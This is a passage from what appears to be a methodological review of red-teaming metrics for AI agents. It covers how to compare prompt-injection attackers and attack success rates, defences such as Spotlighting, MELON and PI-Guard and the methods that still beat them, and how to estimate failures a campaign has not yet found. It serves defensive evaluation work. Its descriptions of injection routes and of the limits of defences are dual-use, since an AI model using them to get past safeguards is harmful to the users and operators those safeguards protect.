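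The order is the same on AgentDojo at eight successes, with 14.3 techniques for PIMiner and 10.1 for the full sweep. The sweep overtakes PIMiner only at about 60 successes. Comparing attackers at one equal sample size is therefore not enough to show which is broader, because the answer can depend on the size chosen. A curve over many sample sizes would show where the order changes.

The number of labels per prompt can also bias a comparison in the other direction. Damianakis and Psounis use the Jaccard distance to measure how much the techniques in two successful injections differ. The distance is 0 if the sets of techniques are identical and 1 if they share none. The average distance on AgentDojo was 0.75 for the full sweep, 0.60 for PIMiner and 0.33 for Climbing the Hill. Part of the sweep's advantage comes from having fewer labels per injection, since small sets are less likely to overlap.

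### Checking for circularity

AutoPI writes its injections from the PIAtlas taxonomy, and the coverage measure counts techniques from the same taxonomy. A high score could therefore reflect the taxonomy more than real variety in the attacks. Damianakis and Psounis reduce this risk by labelling every attacker's successful attacks from the text alone, regardless of which technique was requested, but the labels still come from PIAtlas.

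They therefore added a check that does not use the taxonomy. They replaced the attacker's goal in each injection with a placeholder and used a language model to turn the rest into a vector. Similar texts have similar vectors, so the average distance between vectors measures variety. They also calculated the Vendi score,

$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of similarities between the $k$ injections, divided by $k$. The score is an effective number of distinct injections. It is 1 if they are all identical and $k$ if they have nothing in common.

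The fixed template contains five techniques, but its Vendi score is 1.0 because its 98 successes are the same text with different goals. On the same number of successes, the full sweep and PIMiner both scored 9.7, and Climbing the Hill scored 5.9. With a second vector model, PIMiner scored higher than the sweep. In the scenarios where the fixed template failed, the sweep scored highest with both vector models.

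This supports the finding that Climbing the Hill's attacks are narrow, at least under the main vector model. The evidence that AutoPI's attacks are more varied than PIMiner's is weaker, because the result depends on the vector model and the scenarios. Vector distances are also imperfect, since superficial changes to a text can increase them.

### The effect of stopping at the first success

To save compute, AutoPI stops testing a scenario as soon as one injection succeeds. This doesn't affect the ASR, which needs only one success per scenario. But AutoPI credits the success only to the techniques in that injection, and it never tries the later techniques on that scenario. Most obfuscation techniques come near the end of the sweep, so their share of the successes is probably too low.

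Of the 132 sub-techniques, 54 did not appear in any of the full sweep's successes. Some may not work against Qwen. Others may have come too late in the sweep, so the coverage figure can understate what the sweep would have found if it had continued.

Stopping early distorts failure rates within rules even more. Suppose techniques A and B would each make the model fail on the same 40 of 100 scenarios and no others. If the tool tries A first, the model fails in 40% of A's trials, and the tool then tries B only on the other 60 scenarios. The model never fails in those 60 trials, so the upper bound on B's failure rate is 4.9%, although its rate over all 100 scenarios would be 40%.

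Testers can avoid this by running every technique on every scenario, which AutoPI allows. If that requires too many runs, they can do it for a random sample of scenarios. Shuffling the order of techniques for each scenario would spread the credit more evenly, but later techniques would still be run on harder scenarios on average.

### A robust target leaves little to compare

Against Claude Haiku 5.5, the full sweep broke six of 97 scenarios and covered 9 of the 34 techniques, compared with 31 against Qwen. The Haiku campaign was not necessarily less thorough, because Haiku is more robust, there were fewer scenarios, and Damianakis and Psounis required all three labelling calls to agree. The sweep still made up to 529 attempts in each scenario it did not break, which a report giving only the share of broken techniques (26%) would omit.

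The paper's abstract describes AutoPI's ASR against Haiku as 20% to 50% higher than the other adaptive attackers'. That is six broken scenarios against five, or six against four on the smaller set that AutoDojo supports. The fixed template alone broke four. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, so they are weak evidence about which attacker is better.

### ASPIRE: distinct vulnerabilities and defences

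*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) counts a different unit, the vulnerability. Each vulnerability is a distinct combination of the harmful consequence the test aims for, the injection method and the place where the attacker plants the text, such as an email or a calendar entry, with at least one successful test. *ASPIRE*'s ASR is the share of executed tests that succeed, while AutoPI's is a share of scenarios, so the two papers' rates are not comparable.

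ASPIRE has one component that looks for new vulnerabilities and another that repeats and extends those it has already found. He and colleagues compared the two components on AgentDojo and a second benchmark, AgentDyn. In the last row, the 96 vulnerabilities are the total for both benchmarks, while the ASR is for AgentDojo alone:

| Search | ASR | Distinct vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
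| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

Combining the two searches gave the best result on both measures, but part of the gain may come from running more tests, since each search has its own quota.

He and colleagues then added three defences to the target. Spotlighting marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it. MELON reruns the agent with the user's task hidden to identify actions that don't depend on that task. PI-Guard is a classifier for detecting injections.

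| Defence | ASR on AgentDojo | ASR on AgentDyn | Methods that still worked | Distinct vulnerabilities (both benchmarks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 37.8% | 6 | 96 |
| Spotlighting | 45.9% | 36.3% | 6 | 89 |
| MELON | 51.0% | 30.6% | 6 | 78 |
| PI-Guard | 42.0% | 29.8% | 6 | 84 |

Every defence lowered the ASR, but all six methods still worked. PI-Guard reduced the ASR most, while MELON removed the most vulnerabilities, so a developer's choice between them may depend on which measure they use. Counting the methods that still work is too coarse to distinguish the defences, because a method counts even if it works only once.

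ASPIRE also adapts its tests to each target, so the defences did not all face the same tests. In AgentDojo's office tasks, the ASR rose from 35.4% without a defence to 47.7% with Spotlighting. He and colleagues suggest that Spotlighting's markings may have helped the model read the injected text, or that clear refusals may have led the search to abandon weak attacks sooner. If the second explanation is right, the higher rate reflects better-chosen tests rather than a weaker target.

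ASPIRE's final map separates confirmed vulnerabilities from partial successes, failed tests and untried combinations. A single coverage percentage cannot distinguish tested combinations from broken ones.

### When two attack success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues treat each observed attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on the requests, the attacker's resources and the definition of success. They set out two conditions that make a comparison of ASRs meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, is that it makes sense to compare the underlying probabilities. The second, measurement validity, is that each observed rate validly measures its own probability.

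They illustrate a failure of coherence with a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. More patients would not make that comparison fair.

Published red-teaming results contain similar mismatches. One study reported an ASR of 89% for a method that varies a model's sampling settings, and 31% for the gradient-based search GCG. But the first method had 392 attempts at each request, while GCG had one. A request with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

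Chouldechova and colleagues also sent harmful requests without any jailbreak to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each, with highly random sampling. At least one response succeeded for 83% of requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on the same model, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so these figures are not exactly comparable, but repetition alone accounts for much of the jailbreaks' apparent success.

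Judges can make equally safe models look different. If $\alpha$ is the true probability of success, the expected ASR is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of unsuccessful attacks that it wrongly accepts. Suppose $\alpha$ is 50% for two models. If the judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first, the expected ASR is 46%. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the second, it is 60%. The judge is 80% accurate on both, so checking its overall accuracy would not reveal the problem.

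Wan and colleagues applied eight judges to the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models. The attack success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, and two of the judges disagreed about which model was more vulnerable. A person's labels showed little difference between the models. The judges disagreed about only 112 responses, but those included 39 of the 48 that the person had labelled successful. When the target is robust, the choice of judge can therefore change the verdict on most of the successful attacks, and so change which rules count as broken.

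The requests can also be unsuitable. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activity from an earlier study. Complying with one would clearly have broken the policy they were meant to test, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. They also warn against comparing risk areas unless the requests are equally difficult. The same applies to attack techniques. If testers try role play on mild requests and encoding on very dangerous ones, the difference in failure rates may come entirely from the requests.

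### Applying the conditions to coverage

The share of rules tested is easier to compare than the other two figures, because it does not depend on whether the attacks succeed. For two campaigns that aim to compare attackers, the requirements are:

| What should match | Share tested | Share broken | Failure rate within a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of rules and labelling method | yes | yes | yes |
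| Judge and definition of success | no | yes | yes |
| Difficulty of the requests | no | yes | yes |
| Valid trials per rule | only the required minimum | yes | no, but fewer trials make the estimate less precise |
| Version and settings of the target | no, if the same rules are feasible | yes | yes |

To compare two targets, testers should instead keep the attacker the same. An adaptive attacker will write different prompts for each target, so testers also need to give it the same starting information and budget each time. Replaying one fixed set of prompts gives a more controlled comparison, but it does not show how well each target resists an attacker that adapts.

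The share of broken rules depends heavily on the number of trials. Suppose each of 12 techniques makes the target fail in 1% of independent trials. A campaign with 30 trials per technique will break about three of them on average, and one with 300 trials per technique will break about eleven. The larger campaign appears to have had a much weaker target or a much stronger attacker, even though the failure rates are identical.

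Equal effort can also be defined in several ways. In the AgentDojo experiment, one attempt took about 0.6 GPU-seconds for AutoPI and 14 for PIMiner, so equal numbers of attempts would have given PIMiner more than 20 times as much computing. Comparing attackers at equal cost makes sense when deciding which one to buy or run. Equal numbers of valid trials are more useful for measuring how a target responds to each rule. Comparing equal numbers of successes shows how varied the successful attacks are, but ignores how hard they were to find.

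If two campaigns differ, testers can sometimes correct the comparison if they kept a detailed log. They can compare only the rules on both lists, relabel the prompts by one method, and have the same judge reassess the stored responses. They can also randomly reduce the larger campaign to the same number of valid trials per rule as the smaller one. For example, a rule with three failures in 300 independent trials has a 27% chance of showing any failure in a random 30 of them, so it should count as 0.27 of a broken rule in a comparison at 30 trials.

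The log cannot correct for a change in the target between campaigns. Providers can update or withdraw a hosted model, so Damianakis and Psounis record versions and dates and release the injections they generated. If the old version is still available, testers can rerun the prompts on both versions. Otherwise, a difference between the two campaigns could come from the attackers, the update or both.

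## Estimating the failures a campaign has not found

Rule coverage and the share of broken rules describe prompts that a team has already sent, so they don't give the chance that the next prompt will expose a new kind of failure. Ecologists have a similar problem when they survey a forest and want to know how many species they missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their methods to fuzzing.

### Inputs as animals, behaviours as species

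Ecologists catch individual animals in a forest and identify the species of each. In Böhme's version, the forest is the set of all inputs the fuzzer can generate. Each test input is an individual, and its species is what the program does with it, such as following a particular path through the code or crashing in a particular way. In red teaming, the species could be types of failure, such as revealing private data or obeying an instruction planted in an email.

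The methods rest on the hypothesis that nearly all the information about undiscovered species is in the rare ones already found. If a sample of 1,000 beetles includes 40 species with a single specimen each, there are probably many more species to find, but if every species has at least 20 specimens, there are probably few left to find.

Böhme's main example is a run of the fuzzer AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads images. After 12 hours, AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs and found nearly 5,000 paths, the last of them 18 minutes earlier. For deciding whether to stop, the number of rare paths is a much steadier measure than the time since the last discovery, which can change by up to four orders of magnitude several times a minute.

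### The chance of something new

The discovery probability is the chance that the next input drawn from the same generator shows a type not yet seen. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes, is

$$\hat{U}(n) = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs and $f_1$ the number of types that appeared exactly once, called singletons.

To see why this works, suppose that each input shows type $i$ with probability $p_i$. The type stays unseen through $n$ independent inputs with probability $(1-p_i)^n$, so the expected discovery probability is

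$$\mathbb{E}[U(n)] = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n$$

For a type to be a singleton, one input must show it and the other $n-1$ must not. Any of the $n$ inputs can be the one that does, so the expected number of singletons is

$$\mathbb{E}[f_1] = \sum_i n\,p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$$

Dividing by $n$ gives $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$, which is the expected discovery probability after $n-1$ inputs. On average, the estimate is therefore very slightly higher than the discovery probability after $n$ inputs. The tester doesn't need to know how many types exist or how common they are.

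After 12 hours on libjpeg-turbo, 447 paths were singletons, so the discovery probability was about 7 in a million, or one new path every 142,000 inputs. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths were singletons, so the discovery probability had fallen to one new path every 1.3 million inputs.

### A lower bound on the number of types

The statistician Anne Chao's estimate of the total number of types also uses $f_2$, the number that appeared exactly twice. If the campaign has found $S(n)$ types, the estimate is

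$$\hat{S} = S(n) + \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

If $f_2$ is zero, $f_1(f_1-1)/2$ replaces $f_1^2/(2f_2)$.

The added term estimates the smallest number of unseen types consistent with the counts. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the expected number of unseen types is at least $\frac{n-1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}[f_1]^2/(2\,\mathbb{E}[f_2])$, with equality when all types are equally likely. There is no matching upper bound, because any number of extremely rare types could exist without appearing in the sample. The bound holds for expected values, so an estimate from a single sample can be too high.

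For libjpeg-turbo, this put the share of reachable paths already found at 77.6% after 12 hours and 97.9% after 24.

### A red-team example

Suppose a team sends 1,000 prompts drawn at random from a fixed generator, and each response shows at most one type of failure. The team finds nine types, of which four appear once and two appear twice. Then

$$\hat{U} = \frac{4}{1000} = 0.4\%, \qquad \hat{S} = 9 + \frac{999}{1000}\cdot\frac{4^2}{2\times 2} \approx 13$$

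The team can expect a new type of failure about once in 250 prompts, and it has probably missed at least four types. (Responses without a failure form a tenth type, but they are far too common to affect $f_1$ or $f_2$.)

Böhme also gives a formula for how many new types another $m$ inputs should reveal. If $u$ is the estimated number of unseen types, it is equivalent to

$$u\left[1-\left(1+\frac{f_1}{nu}\right)^{-m}\right]$$

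With $u = 4$, another 1,000 prompts should find two or three more types and reduce the discovery probability to about 0.15%. The team can use this estimate to decide whether those prompts are worth running. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Lee and colleagues) suggests a similar stopping rule for fuzzing, such as ending a campaign when it finds fewer than ten new branches in 15 minutes.

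These figures are rough because they depend on so few singletons. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of zero to about 1% for the discovery probability.

Statisticians also use "coverage" in a sense that could badly mislead readers of a red-team report. Sample coverage is the share of the generator's output that belongs to types already seen, or one minus the discovery probability. In this example it is 99.6%, although the team has found at most about 69% of the estimated types (9 of 13). Neither figure is rule coverage, which depends on the techniques the team tried. Even specialists can confuse the terms, as Böhme does in a footnote to *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018) that equates sample coverage with the discovery probability.

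### When no failure has appeared

If a campaign finds no failures, it has no failure types to count, so the number of singletons and the estimate are both zero. An estimate of zero in this case is not evidence that the target is safe.

Böhme solves this by counting ordinary behaviours. Suppose a tester groups inputs by the path they take, then splits each group into inputs that expose an error and inputs that do not. If no error has appeared, every error-exposing group is still undiscovered, so the combined probability of those groups cannot exceed the discovery probability. Splitting the groups also leaves the number of singletons unchanged, because no input so far has exposed an error. The Good-Turing estimate for paths therefore estimates an upper bound on the residual risk, the chance that the next input exposes an error.

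A red team could group responses by the prompt's technique and the kind of reply, such as a full refusal, a partial refusal or a harmless answer. If six groups in 1,000 clean trials had only one response each, the estimated bound would be 0.6%.

However, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 0.3% for the same 1,000 clean trials, without any grouping. For independent trials, the Good-Turing estimate is a looser bound than the rule of three whenever there are more than three singletons, although Böhme argues that information about species makes estimates of residual risk more accurate. After 24 hours of testing libjpeg-turbo, the Good-Turing estimate was about 30 times as high as the rule of three. The Good-Turing estimate is more useful once a campaign has found some failures and the team wants to know whether other kinds remain.

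Both bounds also depend on the judge. Böhme notes that his guarantee covers only errors that the testing tools can detect, so a failure that the judge consistently misses will not affect the estimate, however common it is.

### Evidence from fuzzing campaigns

Böhme added the estimates to AFL and ran it on six widely used open-source programs, ten times each for 100 hours. The table gives the average number of paths found in four of the programs and, in brackets, the estimated share of all reachable paths:

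| Program | After 6 hours | After 48 hours | After 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| json | 2,612 (98.7%) | 2,657 (99.9%) | 2,665 (99.9%) |
| ffmpeg | 2,420 (71.8%) | 2,554 (99.3%) | 2,568 (99.6%) |
| openssl | 1,041 (86.3%) | 1,356 (93.3%) | 1,444 (88.6%) |
| libxml2 | 5,071 (57.3%) | 6,672 (67.3%) | 7,656 (66.0%) |

The estimate that little remained to be found in json after six hours was correct. The estimate for ffmpeg was much too high, since AFL had already found 94% of the paths it would find in 100 hours. AFL kept finding paths in openssl between 48 and 100 hours, but the estimated share of paths found fell because the estimated total grew faster.

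Böhme continued the libxml2 runs to 800 hours, and they found 10,846 paths on average. The estimates at 48 hours had implied a total of about 9,900, which is consistent with a lower bound. A tester who treated 9,900 as the actual total would have expected the campaign to finish too early.

The estimated total came within 10% of the reference value in the first 12 hours for four of the six programs, and in 48 hours for the other two. The reference value was the estimate at 100 hours, so this shows that the estimates stabilized but not that they were accurate. Estimates of the discovery probability were similar across the ten runs of each program but differed by several orders of magnitude between programs.

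Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, made a more direct test. They estimated the discovery probability after a given number of inputs, then ran that many more and counted how many reached new code. They used random fuzzing on eight programs and found that the Good-Turing estimate was usually too high.

The main reason was that a single input can show many new types at once. In Lee and Böhme's illustration, one execution enters a rarely used part of a program and reaches about 1,000 new pieces of code. After 100 inputs there are 1,021 singletons, and dividing by 100 gives an estimate of 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that contain at least one singleton. Only three of the 100 do, so their estimate is 3%.

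The corrected estimator's median error was about a fifth of the Good-Turing estimate's. The reduction ranged from fiftyfold on the database program Sqlite3 to almost none on the image library Libpng. A red team should make the same correction if one run can show several failure types. For example, a single run in which an agent leaks a file, deletes another and sends money to an attacker may add three singletons.

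Lee and Böhme also looked for better estimators in an earlier paper, *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024), for the case where each input has exactly one type. They derived one whose bias shrinks exponentially as the sample grows, but its results varied too much from sample to sample to be practical. They then wrote a program that searches for a suitable formula for each sample. The resulting estimators had about 80% of the Good-Turing estimate's mean squared error, which makes the typical error about a tenth smaller. For most red teams, the choice of prompts and labels will matter much more than this improvement.

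### Adaptive attackers

All of this evidence comes from ordinary programs. Researchers have also applied Good-Turing methods to language models, but to explain why the models state false facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a result about arbitrary facts such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has only learned to predict text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Here too, the number of facts seen once indicates how many were never seen. But this result concerns training data, and it does not show how well the estimates would work for a red-team campaign.

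The estimates require every prompt to come from the same distribution. A generator may choose role play twice as often as encoding, as long as that ratio stays fixed throughout the campaign. Many attack tools violate this requirement because they change which prompts they generate based on which earlier ones worked.

In fuzzing, the estimates are usually too low because each input that the fuzzer AFL saves makes nearby code easier to reach. On libjpeg-turbo, the number of paths found seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000, but shortly before six hours AFL suddenly found many more. Böhme calls this effect adaptive bias. The bias shrinks as discoveries become rarer, because AFL then has fewer new inputs to save. A jailbreak tool could similarly find one template that leads to a whole family of failures.

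Red-team tools can also bias the estimates upwards by producing too many singletons, if they discard near-duplicates or avoid types they have already found. If testers try every combination once, each combination is a singleton, so the estimated chance that the next prompt uses a new combination is 100%, even if none are left. If they try each combination 30 times, there are no singletons and the estimate is zero. The testers' plan alone determines both figures. Böhme therefore excludes tools that systematically send every input down a new path.

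Researchers have developed corrections for coverage-guided fuzzing. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, introduced two kinds, which Lee and Böhme later compared with their own. The Reset estimator counts singletons only since the fuzzer last added an input, or the last few inputs, to its pool. The Mean Local estimator, which generally worked better, makes a separate estimate for each input in the pool:

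$$\hat{U} = \sum_t q_t\,\frac{f_{1,t}}{n_t}$$

Here $q_t$ is the chance that the fuzzer next picks input $t$, $n_t$ is the number of times it has already picked $t$, and $f_{1,t}$ is the number of singletons from those attempts. An input that the fuzzer has never picked contributes $q_t$, and a picked input without singletons contributes $q_t/(n_t+2)$.

A red team could use the same formula for a pool of attack templates. Suppose a tool has used an old template 400 times, with two singletons, and a new one ten times, with three. The pooled estimate is 5/410, or 1.2%. If the tool will pick the new template 20% of the time from now on, the corrected estimate is

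$$0.8\times\frac{2}{400} + 0.2\times\frac{3}{10} = 6.4\%$$

The pooled figure is much lower because it gives the new template so little weight. But ten uses is a very small sample, and the correction cannot account for templates the tool has not yet written.

When Lee and Böhme combined Mean Local with their method of counting inputs, the error in coverage-guided fuzzing fell by up to a factor of ten compared with the Good-Turing version. This is promising for tools that keep a pool of prompts, but the experiments did not test the correction on an attacker model that rewrites its whole strategy after each reply.

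### The generator's odds are not the attacker's

Even with random prompts, the discovery probability applies only to the generator that produced them. An attacker may prefer a technique that the generator rarely uses or cannot produce. Böhme compares this to a survey of the world's rainforests that misses Madagascar, where many species live nowhere else. Since the full set of attacks is open-ended, a red team can never rule out that its generator misses some of them.

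The team can at least recalculate the estimate for different preferences among the techniques it did use. Suppose that in the example of 1,000 prompts, one technique accounted for 100 prompts and three of the four singletons. About 3% of its prompts showed a type that appeared nowhere else, compared with 0.1% of the other 900. The result then depends on how often the attacker uses that technique:

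| Share of prompts that use the technique | Estimated discovery probability |
|---|---|
| 10% (the generator) | 0.4% |
| 50% | 1.6% |
| 100% | 3.0% |

The calculation is possible only if the team has recorded the technique in each prompt and how often the generator chose it.

### How labels change the estimate

The number of failure types also depends on how the testers divide them. The effect can be large, because the estimates depend entirely on the rare types, where a single decision matters most:

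| Labels in the example | Types found | Seen once | Seen twice | Discovery probability | Estimated minimum number of types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 | 4 | 2 | 0.4% | 13 |
| Two single failures merged into one type | 8 | 2 | 3 | 0.2% | 9 |
| One pair of failures split into two types | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0.6% | 28 |

All three rows describe the same 1,000 responses. The estimated number of types more than triples from the second row to the third, so a report should always define the types when it gives this estimate. Ecologists have similar difficulty classifying species. Böhme cites a study in which even experts were right only 60% of the time when they judged whether two pictures showed the same species of bumblebee.

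Mistakes by the judge tend to raise the estimates. If the judge wrongly flags five safe responses and each looks like a different rare failure, the number of singletons rises from four to nine and the discovery probability from 0.4% to 0.9%. Testers should therefore check every singleton by hand, which takes little time because there are usually few.

### Single rules fill up before combinations

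The choice of unit also affects how complete a campaign appears. *AutoRedClaw* reports that its tool, which generates attacks on AI agents with persistent memory and settings, covered all nine risk categories and all twelve attack strategies within the first 500 successful attacks. A tester who tracked only those categories and strategies would have measured 100% coverage from then on.

The 108 combinations of the two filled more slowly. The earlier figure of more than 95 was for attacks that start from a poisoned memory or settings file. The equivalent figure for attacks that try to plant the poison was more than 65. If each combination had been equally likely, 500 random successes would have covered about 107 of them. The successes were therefore concentrated on some combinations, or many of the others were impossible or very difficult.

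Testers cannot use the Good-Turing or Chao formulas to estimate how many of the missing combinations remain to be found, because the tool does not draw its attacks independently. It counts the samples of each combination and steers the generator toward those with few and away from familiar patterns. Without this steering, according to *AutoRedClaw*, a generator tends to return to a few familiar pairings, so its curve would probably rise even more slowly.

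### A separate random arm

The simplest way to get valid estimates from a campaign with an adaptive attacker is to reserve part of the budget for a random arm, a set of prompts drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Lee and Böhme created a random fuzzer for their experiments by turning off AFL++'s coverage guidance and the stages that mutate inputs in a fixed order. A red team could proceed as follows:

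1. List the techniques, harm areas and delivery modes, and give each a stated weight.
2. Fix the number of valid prompts in advance.
3. For each prompt, draw a technique, a harm area and a delivery mode at random according to the weights, then generate the text without using earlier results.
4. Run the prompt in a new conversation, with the target's memory and files restored to the same starting state.
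5. Keep near-duplicates, and replace prompts only if they are invalid, regardless of how the target responded.
6. Calculate the estimates from the random arm alone.

The target may still choose its words at random. Böhme's *Assurance in Software Testing* distinguishes this random variation, which statistical methods can handle, from variation caused by one test changing the conditions for the next. Step 4 prevents the second kind.

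Ten prompts from one template are not independent draws. If the template exposes a rare failure, all ten may trigger it, so that failure type will not count as a singleton and the estimate will be too low. The team should draw a new template for each prompt or treat each batch of ten as one input.

The team can also check the random and adaptive arms against each other. If the random arm's results give an estimated minimum of 13 failure types but the two arms together have found 20, that minimum was far below the true total. The adaptive attacker may have found types that the random generator produces very rarely or never.

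Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) plan a similar comparison for software in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, a registered report written before there were results. Some researchers believe that adaptive bias becomes negligible once a campaign has as many types seen once as seen twice. To test this, Attanayake and colleagues will run guided and random fuzzers from the same starting inputs and check whether the estimates agree at that point. They will also use artificial programs in which they know exactly how much code is reachable.

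A random arm can need many prompts to find failures in a robust target. If 1% of random prompts succeed, 1,000 prompts produce about ten failures. If each is of a different type, the discovery probability equals the 1% failure rate, and the estimated minimum of 55 types is based on no repeated observations. A small arm is also imprecise, since with 200 prompts each singleton adds half a percentage point to the discovery probability. In such cases the team should report the counts and leave out the estimated number of types.

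## Does higher rule coverage mean more failures found?

It is unclear whether a campaign that covers 90% of a list of rules is more likely to find a model's weaknesses than one that covers 60%, though developers will probably assume it is. Software researchers have long tested the same assumption about code coverage, and they still disagree. There is much less evidence for language models, and most of it comes from studies of slightly different questions.

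### Coverage and faults in five Java programs

The best-known negative result comes from Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*. They took five large Java programs and drew 31,000 random suites from the tests the programs' own developers had written. For each program, they drew 1,000 suites of each size, starting with 3, 10 and 30 tests and going up to 3,000 where the program had that many.

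Inozemtseva and Holmes measured each suite's ability to find faults by mutation testing. A tool makes thousands of copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a reversed condition. A suite detects a mutant if at least one of its tests fails on it. For each suite, they calculated the share of all mutants it detected and the share it detected among mutants in code it ran.

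They then compared each score with coverage using Kendall's τ, a correlation that is 1 if two measures rank the suites in the same order, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. These are the results for statement coverage with suites of all sizes together:

| Program | Lines of code | τ with share of all mutants detected | τ with share detected in code that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
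| Apache POI (Microsoft documents) | 283,845 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Closure (JavaScript compiler) | 724,089 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| HSQLDB (database) | 178,018 | 0.81 | −0.35 |
| JFreeChart (charts) | 125,659 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Joda Time (dates and times) | 80,462 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

These correlations are strong partly because larger suites both cover more code and detect more mutants. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites of the same size, every correlation fell. For Joda Time, it dropped to about zero. For Apache POI, the correlation between coverage and the share of all mutants detected fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on suite size. In general, coverage correlated moderately with the share of all mutants detected and weakly with the share detected among mutants in code that the suite ran.

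The negative figure for HSQLDB shows how broader testing can be less thorough. Its wider suites contained tests that ran a lot of code but detected few of the mutants in it. A red team could likewise cover every technique but find few failures if it gave each one a single careless trial.

Stricter kinds of coverage did not predict the scores better. Inozemtseva and Holmes conclude that low coverage may reveal an inadequate suite, but a suite with high coverage is not necessarily effective, so a fixed percentage is a poor target. One weakness is that they treated any mutant that the developers' full suite missed as harmless. This excluded 35% of the mutants for Apache POI, some of which may have been real faults that the developers had not thought to test for.

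### The dispute over suite size

Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) argue in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* that researchers should not hold the number of tests fixed in this way. Developers write tests to exercise a feature or reproduce a bug, not to reach a set number, so coverage and size normally rise together. Holding size fixed leaves coverage less room to vary, so its correlation with fault detection has to shrink. The drop therefore doesn't show that size was the real cause.

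They also describe a statistical trap for studies that ask whether a suite catches one particular fault. The answer is yes or no, and a yes-or-no outcome can't correlate perfectly with a continuous score. If a share $p$ of the suites catch the fault and the score is normally distributed, the largest possible correlation is

$$r_{\max} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi p(1-p)}}\, e^{-z^2/2}$$

where $z$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $p$. The maximum is about 0.8 when half the suites catch the fault, and 0.58 when 10% or 90% do. For one fault in Closure, 23 of the 6,068 available tests reveal it. A random tenth of the tests includes at least one of those 23 about 91% of the time, so even an ideal measure could not get above 0.56.

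This objection matters less for Inozemtseva and Holmes, who counted thousands of mutants at once. It would matter a great deal in red teaming if researchers recorded only whether each campaign broke the model. Nearly every campaign against a very robust or very weak target would then have the same result, and coverage would seem irrelevant whether or not it helped find failures.

Chen and colleagues ran a different experiment with 231 real faults. For each fault, they went through the developers' tests in random order and kept a test only if it covered something new. At every step, they compared this set with a random set of the same size. On average, the sets chosen for coverage were more likely to reveal the fault than the random sets. The sets chosen for coverage also did at least as well as sets chosen to detect mutants, until there was nothing left to cover.

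When Chen and colleagues reduced test sets that revealed a fault to only the tests needed for full coverage, the reduced sets often missed the fault. Most sets reduced to the tests needed to detect all the mutants still revealed it. The most effective method was to select tests for coverage first and then for mutants.

The two papers' results are compatible. Among random suites of equal size, the one with higher coverage is only slightly more likely to be better at finding failures. But a tester choosing the next test does better to pick one that covers something new than to pick at random. For a red team, this supports using coverage to plan prompts more strongly than it supports using coverage to grade finished campaigns.

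### Combinations of settings

Rule coverage of prompts is closer to t-way coverage than to code coverage, because both count choices in the input. Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, compared t-way coverage and other input measures with the number of faults found. They used 295,624 test suites of 2 to 50 tests on eight open-source programs, including the text-search tool grep and the Linux kernel. (Havrikov and colleagues compared k-path coverage with branch coverage, which is itself only a stand-in for faults.)

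Three-way coverage was the best predictor of faults found, explaining 59% of the variation on average across 32 test scenarios. Two-way coverage reached 100% too early to separate good suites from very good ones. For four or more settings, there were so many combinations that every suite covered only a small share. Results also varied widely between scenarios. With random suites, three-way coverage explained 95% of the variation in one grep scenario and 4% in one for the compression tool gzip.

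The link is probably weaker in red teaming. Qin and colleagues appear to have analysed suites of all sizes together, so part of the correlation may again come from size. For the three largest programs, they also defined each fault by the combinations of settings that trigger it, and counted the fault as found if a test contained one of those combinations. This almost guarantees that coverage and fault detection are related. In red teaming, trying an attack technique doesn't guarantee that a failure will be found, since the technique may make a model fail in only one trial out of fifty.

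In some scenarios, Qin and colleagues varied only the first 40%, 60% or 80% of the settings, left the rest at their defaults, and excluded any fault that the varied settings could not trigger. Even with those faults excluded, the share of variation explained for the Linux kernel fell from 81% with all the settings to 53% with the shortest list, though for grep it rose. A red team cannot exclude the failures that its list of rules leaves out, and those may be the most serious ones.

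### New cases for the gaps in a taxonomy

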